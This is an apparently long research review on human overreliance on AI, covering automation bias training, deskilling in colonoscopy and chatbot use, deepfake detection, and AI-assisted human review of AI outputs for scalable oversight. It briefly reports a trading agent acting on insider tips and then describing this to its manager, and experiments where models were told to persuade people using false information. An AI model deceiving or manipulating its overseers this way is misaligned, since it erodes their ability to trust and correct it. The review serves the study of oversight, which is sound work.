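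Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text on AI reduced both overreliance and underreliance. They also cite Chiang and Yin, who found that warning participants that an AI performed worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance. That warning helps people recognize when to be suspicious, while a list of ChatGPT's limitations mostly encourages suspicion in general. In a third experiment, by Bo and colleagues, reminders to verify the AI's output reduced both overreliance and underreliance, although a similar prompt in Skitka's flight simulator had no effect. A study of 36 Estonian teenagers is therefore not enough to conclude that brief lessons never work.

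### A workshop where pupils practised

Reading about a tool's mistakes is different from practising what to do about them. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils aged 13 to 15 discussed common faults in AI answers, then worked in small groups with prompts, the instructions people type into a chatbot. They predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

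Two days later, 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Of these pupils, 76 had attended the workshop and 40 had not. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and the pupils did not know that half of the prompts left out important information.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a prompt with missing information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
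| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a prompt with missing information | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The workshop group did significantly better on everything except the good prompts, where the small difference could easily be chance. The evidence that pupils became more selective is weaker than this pattern suggests. They rejected more bad material and little extra good material, as a trainer would want, but the drop in acceptance was not significantly larger for poor prompts than for good ones. The workshop group was also not significantly better on a standard measure of how well people tell the two apart.

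The stronger evidence is in what pupils did next. Those who had attended the workshop asked twice as many follow-up questions when they had started from a poor prompt, and their judgements of whether the chatbot's answer was correct depended more on the prompt's quality. Unnecessary scepticism also harmed them less. Replacing a good prompt with their own led to worse answers only among pupils who had not attended. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed.

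The comparison was not randomised, however. The school assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the workshop classes may have been better at science to begin with. The researchers also left 27 pupils out of the main analysis because they attended the workshop but missed the test due to end-of-year scheduling. The experiment measured whether pupils accepted a weak question, not whether they accepted a wrong verdict. A teacher with an AI detector usually has no prompt to improve and would learn little from asking the detector a follow-up question. The equivalent skill would be asking the student for earlier drafts.

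A course can change how people describe themselves more than how they behave, or the reverse. In the workshop study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI had essentially no correlation with their final scores (0.01), and the workshop changed what pupils did but barely changed those answers. In the Estonian experiment, pupils who had read the lesson felt that they understood ChatGPT better and could use it more wisely, but they made slightly worse decisions about its answers. A feedback form of the kind given at the end of a detector course would have made the workshop look ineffective and the lesson look helpful.

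### Whether a little knowledge is dangerous

The best statistical support for the idea that training breeds overreliance comes from a study of national security decisions, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). It found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little more knowledge showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject tend to overestimate their grasp of it.

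The curve compares different people, so it doesn't show how one person changes with training. Someone who has learned a little about AI may have done so because they already liked it, and that attitude could explain their deference. In the large annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, people with a more favourable view of AI corrected fewer of its errors. If the curve did describe one person over time, a short course could be the worst possible amount of training. It would make wary staff trust detectors too much, and only much longer training would correct this.

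Evidence about clinicians points to a simpler relationship, in which those who know least defer most. Puppart and Aru cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which clinicians who were "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times more likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation than those who were "extremely familiar" with it. Both studies link a great deal of knowledge with less deference, but their findings conflict on beginners, who are the people a first course is for.

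*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people from the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group had more realistic views of AI and was less susceptible to automation bias. The paper concludes that training in decision-making, and in AI specifically, can reduce the bias. That may be true, but the academy selects its students carefully, so a comparison with the public can't separate the effects of training from differences that existed before they enrolled.

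### What each experiment can and cannot show

None of these experiments studied professionals learning to use an AI detector at work. The trial with physicians comes closest, but it is the only one without an untaught group. The groups labeled "untaught" in the table may still have had basic instructions.

| Study | Participants | Teaching | Wrong verdicts accepted | Correct verdicts rejected | Untaught group |
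|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | University students | Explanation of why the aid might err | Reliance rose, even when unwarranted | Distrust of reliable aids fell | Yes |
| Skitka | 144 students, alone or in pairs | Order to check every directive | No significant change | No figures by group | Yes |
| Skitka | The same experiment | Order to check, plus an explanation of typical errors | Fell from 3.84 to 2.59 out of 6; omission errors unchanged | No figures by group | Yes |
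| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians | 20-hour course on AI | Effect of the course unknown | Effect of the course unknown | No |
| Puppart and Aru | 36 pupils aged 18 to 19 | Text that took about four minutes to read | 48.7%, against 55.9% untaught (not significant) | 36.8%, against 19.1% untaught | Yes, assigned at random |
| Clerc and colleagues | 116 pupils aged 13 to 15 | Two-hour workshop with practice | Not measured; pupils accepted fewer poor prompts | Not measured; no significant change for good prompts | Yes, assigned by class timetable |

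## Does unaided skill fade?

All the experiments on teaching tested people while they could see a tool's output, so they can't show how the same people would judge when the detector was down or couldn't analyse an item. Someone who does badly without the tool may have lost a skill (deskilling), or may never have acquired it because they trained with the tool from the start. Both differ from deference, because a radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear from an AI might still read the same scan well with the AI switched off.

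Results with the tool can hide a loss of skill. Suppose a reviewer catches half of the fakes that the detector in the worked example misses, so that together they catch 95% of all fakes. If the reviewer's skill declines until they catch only 30% of those misses, together they still catch 93%. An employer who looks only at final decisions would barely notice. Even if final decisions did get worse, that wouldn't show that skill had faded, because the reviewer might be deferring to the detector more.

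Only tests without the tool can show whether unaided skill fades. To show that people lost a skill, researchers have to test them unaided before and after they use the tool, and compare them with similar people who never used it. Showing that trainees failed to acquire a skill requires comparing those who learned with the tool and those who learned without it, with the tool switched off for both groups.

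### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a flexible camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI polyp-detection system in late 2021. Afterwards, the AI was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some colonoscopies unaided. The researchers compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. They excluded each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the introduction to give doctors time to get used to the system.

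Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795) before AI was introduced and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were already skilled, since each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and they averaged almost 28 years of experience.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but the totals exclude the suspended screening examinations, so the doctors' overall workload may have grown much less than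 the totals did. The extra patients may also have been less likely to have adenomas in the first place, which may be the bigger problem.

The later patients in Budzyń and colleagues' study were slightly younger, which should lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which should raise it. After the researchers adjusted for sex and age group, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) thinks some confounding probably remains. Zhou also notes that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which can greatly affect how much they find.

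The colonoscopies that doctors did *with* AI provide another reason for doubt. They found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, which is more than they found unaided in the same months but less than they had found unaided before the AI arrived. If lost skill were the whole explanation, these doctors would have been worse with AI than they had been without it a few months earlier. That is possible, but a change in patients would explain more simply why both of the later figures were low. (After adjustment, the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% was not statistically significant.)

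The fall was also uneven. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Unusually high scores tend to fall towards the average when measured again, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the large declines at the clinics that started with the highest rates.

Even if the fall is real, lost skill might not fully explain it. In a letter published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors who can count on AI to spot polyps shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is missing or wrong. The Polish team replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that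 researchers now need to run rigorous trials to determine whether the effect is real.

### Later studies found no lasting loss

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no deskilling in the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

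| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly. For the experienced doctors, the true change could plausibly range from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 2, so the study doesn't rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

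The two studies also tested doctors at different times. The Polish doctors did their unaided colonoscopies during a period when they were still using the AI on other days. The Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI was permanently removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may disappear once people stop using the tool. If so, the Polish doctors had relaxed their search rather than forgotten how to do it. That could still harm patients in a clinic that uses AI only on some days, and it could affect a picture editor whose detector handles photographs but not video.

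The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had less reason to relax. The AI didn't improve their results, possibly because some of them disliked it and made little use of it. People who pay little attention to a tool keep practising their own skills even when it is switched on.

A longer study also found no decline in unaided detection after the AI arrived. According to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, Okumura and colleagues followed doctors at one centre for three years and analysed more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who had started with a detection rate of at least 25% improved, while the others neither improved nor declined. But the research team included developers of the AI system, and doctors can improve over three years for many other reasons, so their improvement could conceal a loss of skill.

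A large and permanent loss of skill among experienced doctors therefore looks less likely than it did when the Polish study came out. A smaller loss, or one that lasts only while they use the tool, is still plausible.

### Ten minutes with a chatbot

Randomised experiments avoid the problem of changing patients, though so far they have used much simpler tasks. For *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments. Some participants worked through a series of problems with a chatbot that had been given the solutions, and others did so alone. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve unaided. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

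| Task | Solved unaided after using AI | Solved by people who never had AI | Skipped after using AI | Skipped by people who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

People who had used the chatbot solved significantly fewer problems in all three experiments. They also skipped more, though the difference in the second experiment could easily be due to chance.

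The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems. People with a chatbot could pass by copying its answers, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment used an unaided test at the start instead, and the gap shrank from 16 points to 6.

Ten minutes with a chatbot can hardly make anyone forget how to add fractions. Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence, and suggest that people find unaided work harder after getting instant answers. But even if chatbot users would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. Missed practice may explain part of the rest, because people without the chatbot had just worked through similar problems on their own and had seen the correct solution whenever they made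 a mistake. The experiments may therefore show people failing to gain a skill as much as losing one.

How people used the chatbot seemed to matter too. In the second experiment, 61% said they had mainly asked it for answers, and they later solved 65% of the problems unaided. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about the same as people who never had a chatbot. Participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these results don't show that asking for hints protects people's skills. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, 12 points more than people who never had one, although both groups had worked unaided. The groups must therefore have differed in other ways, despite similar scores on the first test.

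If asking for answers causes the harm, detectors are worrying because they give a verdict without showing how to reach it. A reviewer who reads "likely AI-generated" learns nothing about how to recognise the next fake.

### Four weeks of judging news

An experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is much closer to detection work. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people in the US and UK judge whether news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. Participants attended three online sessions over four weeks. In each, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone.

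The chatbot raised accuracy on the items people discussed with it by an average of 21 percentage points. Unaided accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items, where accuracy trended down by about 26 points over the four weeks. Accuracy on real items barely changed.

Tiredness or reduced vigilance may explain this decline better than rapid deskilling, because it appeared only just after participants had talked to the chatbot. They also judged four items unaided at the start of each session, and their accuracy on those did not change significantly over the month. If they had lost a skill, that accuracy should have fallen too. MIT's article on the study, Conner-Simons's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, misleadingly describes the 15-point fall as a decline from before the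 study started. The comparison is with people's performance after their first conversations with the chatbot.

The experiment also had no group that judged news for a month without a chatbot. People might have become less careful by the third session anyway, or they might have received harder items, since the study used only 49 items.

Rani and colleagues classed 14 of the 67 participants (21%) as "Dependency Developers", who moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance. This figure comes from what participants wrote about their own thinking, not from their scores. The categories also seem to overlap, because the researchers quote the same answers from one participant to illustrate both a Dependency Developer and a "Growing Skeptic", someone who became more critical of the AI. The 21% therefore only roughly describes how people talked about the chatbot and shouldn't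 be used to estimate how many people lose the ability to judge news.

Over the month, another 18 participants (27%) became more confident that the AI was teaching them something. The average results give no sign that it was, although the paper doesn't report separate scores for this group.

### Learning with the tool from the start

Researchers know even less about people who never worked without a tool. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps trainees and other less experienced doctors detect more adenomas. But it concludes that these trials do not show whether doctors trained with AI are competent without it, and calls this the priority for future research.

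In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors' detection rate rose while they had AI and fell back somewhat when they lost it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final unaided rate was almost the same as at the start, an average of about 17 months earlier. Relying on the AI may have stopped them from improving, or they may have already reached a plateau. Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. We can't tell which explanation is right because the study had no group that trained for the same period without AI. The final phase also included little data from three of the seven doctors, who each did 25 or fewer colonoscopies.

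An employer needs to know whether an analyst has lost the skill or never developed it. An experienced analyst who has become rusty may need only some time working without the detector, but a new analyst who has never worked without one needs practice and feedback to build the skill.

### How much skill is there to lose?

Deskilling is a concern only if people can do the job unaided, and for deepfakes this is often doubtful. Chen and Goh (2026), in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*, showed 195 people aged 21 to 40 a mix of real and deepfake videos of public figures. Participants judged 76% of the videos correctly (79% of the real ones and 72% of the deepfakes) and were equally confident about both kinds.

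That is well above guessing but not good enough for screening. If a reviewer with the same error rates rechecked the 9,330 items that the detector cleared in the worked example, they would catch about 14 of the 20 fakes and wrongly call almost 2,000 genuine items fake. The actual results would probably be worse, because the fakes that get past a detector may also be hard for people to spot. Viewers also have fewer clues when a clip shows a stranger than when it shows a politician whose voice and opinions they know.

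Other results are worse. In *Beyond Seeing Is Believing*, Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro (2026) collected 960 judgements of 96 videos from online workers. The workers rarely mistook authentic videos for manipulated ones, but they missed many manipulations. Combining ten workers' judgements of each video did not help catch the manipulations that most of them had missed. Soprano and colleagues also cite earlier research that found unaided accuracy close to chance under conditions like those online.

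These are members of the public, and a forensic specialist might do much better. But losing the ability to spot fakes by eye would matter little for most people who use a deepfake detector at work, since they may never have been good at it. The ability will probably also become less useful as generators improve, whether or not anyone uses a detector.

Medicine is different because unaided experts are often very good, so they have more skill to lose than editors who can't spot deepfakes by eye. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD* describes a colonoscopy trial in which doctors found adenomas in 53.9% of patients without AI and 54.7% with it. When a tool adds that little, even a small loss of unaided skill could outweigh the benefit. Experts also need unaided skill to catch a tool's mistakes. The NHS mammography readers, for example, working alone, found most of the cancers that the AI had missed.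 A hospital that let this skill fade would lose its main protection against the AI's errors.

### Judging without relying on the pixels

People who can't tell whether a photo or video is genuine by looking at it can still find out in other ways. They can ask who published it first and whether that person was in a position to record it. They can compare it with other footage of the event, or with the weather and buildings at the place it supposedly shows. They can also check its *provenance*, the record of where the file came from and what has happened to it since.

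This kind of evidence can be much stronger than a detector's verdict. The picture editor in the earlier example thought a photograph was 10% likely to be synthetic and raised that to 67% after a flag. Suppose photographers can supply the original file and the frames taken just before and after it for 80% of genuine pictures, and forgers can produce convincing versions for 2% of fakes. If the editor asks for these files and receives them, the chance that the picture is fake drops from 67% to about 5%. If nothing arrives, it rises to about 91%. These percentages are invented, but they show how one request to the photographer could overturn a flag. The check is also fairly independent of the detector, because the blur or compression that causes detector errors doesn't affect whether the photographer kept the other frames.

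MIT's chatbot also depended heavily on context. In a small test before the experiment, it classified 43% of news items correctly when it had the image but no web search, and 79% when it had search results for the headline but no image. Searching works well for events that other outlets have covered, but it helps less with an exclusive photograph from an unknown source, the kind an editor most needs to investigate.

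Knowing the subject may help people more in confirming real material than in exposing fakes. In Chen and Goh's experiment, people who combined what they saw or heard with what they already knew tended to do better on real videos, but the combination of strategies made no significant difference on deepfakes. This is weak evidence, because participants reported their own strategies and most used every kind of cue, but it suggests that general knowledge can't replace checking the source.

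Checking sources is a skill too, and some AI tools could erode it. A detector that analyses only pixels does a task that most people do badly and leaves the rest of the investigation to them. A chatbot that searches the web also checks sources, which people can do well themselves. One participant in the MIT study wrote that the chatbot had checked the stories against multiple sources, and added, "I was fairly passive in this process". A fact-checker who hands that work to a chatbot every day may lose more skill than one who only uses a detector to check whether a picture looks synthetic.

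## People who review AI systems with the help of other AI systems

AI companies need people to judge what their systems produce. A reviewer might check an answer for factual errors, decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan, or judge from a record whether an AI agent acted acceptably. An agent is an AI system that carries out whole tasks, such as writing and running code. Companies use these judgements to train their systems, so training can reward an error that a reviewer misses.

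As AI outputs get longer and harder to assess, researchers are testing whether a second AI model can help the reviewer. This is part of *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. To the reviewer, the second model's answer is much like a detector's verdict. But two AI models often make the same mistakes, so the second model may be wrong on the same items as the system under review.

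### Fewer corrections behind a flat average

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether an assistant's message was deceptive, whether a robot should refuse a household task, or which of two replies a user had preferred. Three people judged each item in each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the human answer.

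In one condition, raters worked alone. In a second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short argument, without showing which one it ranked highest. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

Raters' overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% alone to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But on the items Sonnet got wrong when it answered by itself, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, and on the items Gemini got wrong, it fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Raters made up for this on the items the models got right, where their accuracy rose 7.3 points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini.

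Shi and colleagues describe this tradeoff with two quantities. *Opportunity* is the share of all items on which the person is right and the model is wrong. *Risk* is the share on which the model is right and the person is wrong. Their percentages give the following values for Sonnet.

| Out of 1,000 items | Raters alone | Raters with Sonnet's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 498 | 546 |
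| Only the raters right (opportunity) | 127 | 71 |
| Only Sonnet right (risk) | 155 | 107 |
| Both wrong | 220 | 276 |
| Raters right in total | 625 | 617 |

The total fell by only 8 items, but the raters now corrected 71 of Sonnet's errors instead of 127, a drop of 44%. A rater who always copied Sonnet's answer would get 653 items right, more than the total in either column, but would correct none of Sonnet's errors.

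An organisation can't use all of those corrections, because it doesn't know when to believe the rater. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data and confidence measures for choosing between the human answer and the model's. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources.

The organisation could instead review an item again whenever the rater and Sonnet disagree. Leaving aside items that both got wrong, it would review 282 disagreements per 1,000 items if raters worked alone, and 127 of them (45%) would be errors by Sonnet. If raters had Sonnet's help, it would review only 178 disagreements but would also find fewer of Sonnet's errors, 71 (40%).

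Replacing the raters with a second model would not solve the problem. The unaided raters were slightly less accurate than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. They were useful because their mistakes differed from Sonnet's, and the assistance reduced that difference.

Raters working alone correctly judged 89.7% of the detailed unsafe robot plans, compared with 81.2% for raters helped by Sonnet and 84.9% for those helped by Gemini. Raters with AI help were more accurate on safe plans, so the help seems to have made them more willing to approve plans in general. However, only 11 people made all the unaided judgements of robot plans, so a few unusually cautious raters could account for much of the difference.

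### Choosing from a list that contains the right answer

Sonnet's list sometimes included the right answer even when Sonnet's top choice was wrong. Among raters who picked an answer from the list in such cases, only 11% chose the right one on the deception items and 16% on the items about users' preferences. Picking from the list at random would have been right at least 33% of the time. The raters couldn't see which answer Sonnet ranked highest, so its arguments may have persuaded them, or the same details may have misled both them and Sonnet.

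In one case, a trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips and told its manager that it had considered those tips. The dataset labels this message "not deceptive" because it disclosed the tips. All three unaided raters agreed with the label. All three raters who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the message deceptive, but they were less confident than the unaided raters.

On the questions about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions, so raters were mostly reviewing its answers. Gemini's method should have left the uncertain parts to the rater.

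*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier experiment, suggests that this matters. On 122 low-confidence items, showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the model was right, and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People who answered smaller questions without seeing the model's answers showed no such gap. But where the model was right, they were about 8 points less accurate than people with no help, so this method may have avoided overreliance mainly because it gave little help.

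Raters can also go wrong with an assistant's help without deferring to its conclusion. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the method didn't show it to the raters. The three assisted raters started from different facts that Gemini had filled in, and each named a different wrong director. One of the three unaided raters found the right one.

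### What the comparison can bear

Shi and colleagues ran the three conditions as separate studies, and their records don't show that they assigned raters at random. The people who worked alone may have differed from those who had help, so the figures don't establish that the assistance caused the change. Sonnet provided only the lists and Gemini only the smaller questions, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

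The comparison also uses the answer each model gave alone, which could differ from the advice the raters saw. This matters most for the factual questions, because the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. Raters' accuracy on these questions fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's suggestions. Some of that bad advice must have been on items Sonnet got right alone, so the drop from 36.7% to 20.6% doesn't measure exactly how people respond to a wrong suggestion.

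The researchers also chose tasks that left room for both people and models to improve. They rejected several candidates because a model already scored above 95%, which would have left a person far fewer errors to correct.

Professionals with something definite to check may do better than online raters. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers used AI recommendations to check the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded to a claim. They caught most of the wrong recommendations, though they followed some, and they gained more from the correct ones than they lost from the wrong ones. On most requirements, they did better than the AI alone. A reviewer can often compare a legal requirement with a document, while someone judging whether a message is deceptive may have nothing to consult but the message.

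### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model, which seemed to explain their success.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the conversations and suggested a simpler explanation. On the factual questions, participants took an average of 4.5 turns when they ended up with a right answer and 5.6 when they ended up with a wrong one. They did best when they didn't consult the model at all. Many may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the others. (Hard questions could also simply have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove this.)

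Suppose a reviewer knows the answers to 30 of 100 questions, and the model gets 70% right both on those 30 and on the other 70. The reviewer answers the 30 correctly and accepts the model's answers to the other 70, of which 49 are right. Together they score 79%, and the reviewer corrects 9 of the model's 30 errors.

Now suppose a better model gets 95 of 100 questions right, and the reviewer can't answer any of the five it gets wrong. The reviewer corrects nothing, so together they score 95%, the same as the model alone. The reviewer is as careful and skilled as before, but can't recognise any of the remaining errors.

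This outcome depends on which questions the better model gets wrong. If its errors were still spread evenly across the questions, the reviewer would catch 30% of them. In Shi and colleagues' study, unaided raters were right on over a third of the items that Sonnet 4.6 missed, so people could still catch many of its errors, though stronger models already existed.

More time and a web browser don't necessarily help. Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants estimated which of two answers was right, saw the answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. GPT-4's accuracy was 75%, and theirs was 74%. Others who also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to investigate scored 73%.

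After doing the research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong, though their confidence rose more when the answers were right. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model, which is often only a weak reason for more confidence. If research exposes 30% of wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one, finding nothing should raise the chance that GPT-4 is right from 75% to only 81%.

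For the questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions about what to investigate would help a non-expert find the truth. Every participant saw GPT-4's answer before starting the research, so the experiment can't show whether they would have found more errors by researching first.

### An assistant that was always wrong

Reviewers might eventually learn to distrust a bad assistant. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then received advice on five of them. The researchers controlled how often the adviser was right about the first four. The adviser always disagreed with the participant on the fifth.

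In the third experiment, 420 psychology students were randomly assigned to an assistant that got either all or none of the first four questions right. The fifth question was one the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The table shows how many of the students who talked with the assistant switched to its wrong answer.

| Assistant's record | Students who learned the right answers along the way | Students who did not |
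|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Students who learned the right answers after each question became much less likely to follow the bad assistant. Among students who didn't learn the answers, the assistant's record made no significant difference to how likely they were to follow it. Reviewers of AI systems often lack this kind of feedback, because an organisation that knew the right answers would have little need for a review.

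Feedback can also increase overreliance. Students who had seen the assistant proved right four times were more likely to abandon a correct answer than students who had received no feedback about it (67% compared with 38%). This supports the earlier concern about practice sessions in which the tool happens to make no mistakes.

Across all conditions, 42% of the students who talked to the assistant switched to its answer, compared with 17% of those who only saw a message stating the supposedly correct answer. A reviewer who discusses a case with a chatbot may therefore be easier to mislead than one who sees only a detector's label.

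In the fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded people 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. A perfect record also helped the AI advisers more than the human ones. On the last question, AI advisers persuaded 90% of participants if they had always been right before and 55% if they had been right half the time. For human advisers, the rates were 51% and 45%. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. A respected colleague might have been more persuasive.

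These percentages probably exaggerate what happens with ordinary assistants. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people of an assigned answer and allowed the models to give false information. They also chose confusing questions, which participants in the first three experiments typically got right about half the time. Still, the adviser misled participants even though the instructions warned them that it might be wrong.

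Some participants suspected that the bad assistant was unreliable but followed it anyway. In an earlier experiment without feedback, students thought the assistant that was always wrong had made more errors than the one that was always right. Yet on the last question, where they had little confidence in their own answer, they adopted the two assistants' answers at nearly the same rate, 89% and 90% of the time.

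### Experts who kept their own scores

Noticing an error without acting on it can be harmless if the reviewer has already made an independent judgement. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 people with teaching experience to score 12 educational videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. The experts first scored the videos alone, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and analysed 26 of these planted errors. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

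The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, compared with 10% of the AI scores that were close to correct. They spotted larger errors more easily, disagreeing with 29% of errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. But they revised their own scores only 21% of the time after seeing a planted error, and 17% of the time after seeing a roughly correct AI score.

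An expert who gets a bad suggestion should leave a good score unchanged, so the low revision rate doesn't show that the experts deferred to the AI or failed to act on what they noticed. The disagreement rate would matter more if the experts' job were to approve or reject the AI's scores. More than half of the planted errors drew no clear disagreement, so in that case many of them would presumably have become the official score.

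On the scores that the researchers had not altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's version. No group rescored the videos without AI, so part of this improvement may have come from scoring them a second time. The reference scores also favoured the AI somewhat, because the researcher who set them had seen its comments. When Dong and colleagues used reference scores based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement shrank to between 0.05 and 0.10 points.

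### Approving work that an agent has finished

An agent may take many steps before a person sees any result, so the reviewer has to decide how much of the work to inspect. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI about times when they had accepted its work without checking it carefully. The users said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the system had been doing well. Some did this deliberately, while others realised only afterwards, including one who started checking more carefully after an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

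Several users described staying busy without evaluating anything. They approved commands or told the agent to fix whatever didn't work, and paid attention only to whether the final result seemed to work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced programmers took similar shortcuts. They treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

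People's recollections can't show how often such shortcuts let errors through, so Dissanayake and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 36 people completed short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible checks didn't catch. Participants fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39%). For 34 of the 43 they didn't fix, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

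In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the required checks, for example by running the code again or asking the agent to review it. But they ran a check that could reveal the defect in only 35 cases, and they misread the result in five of those. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

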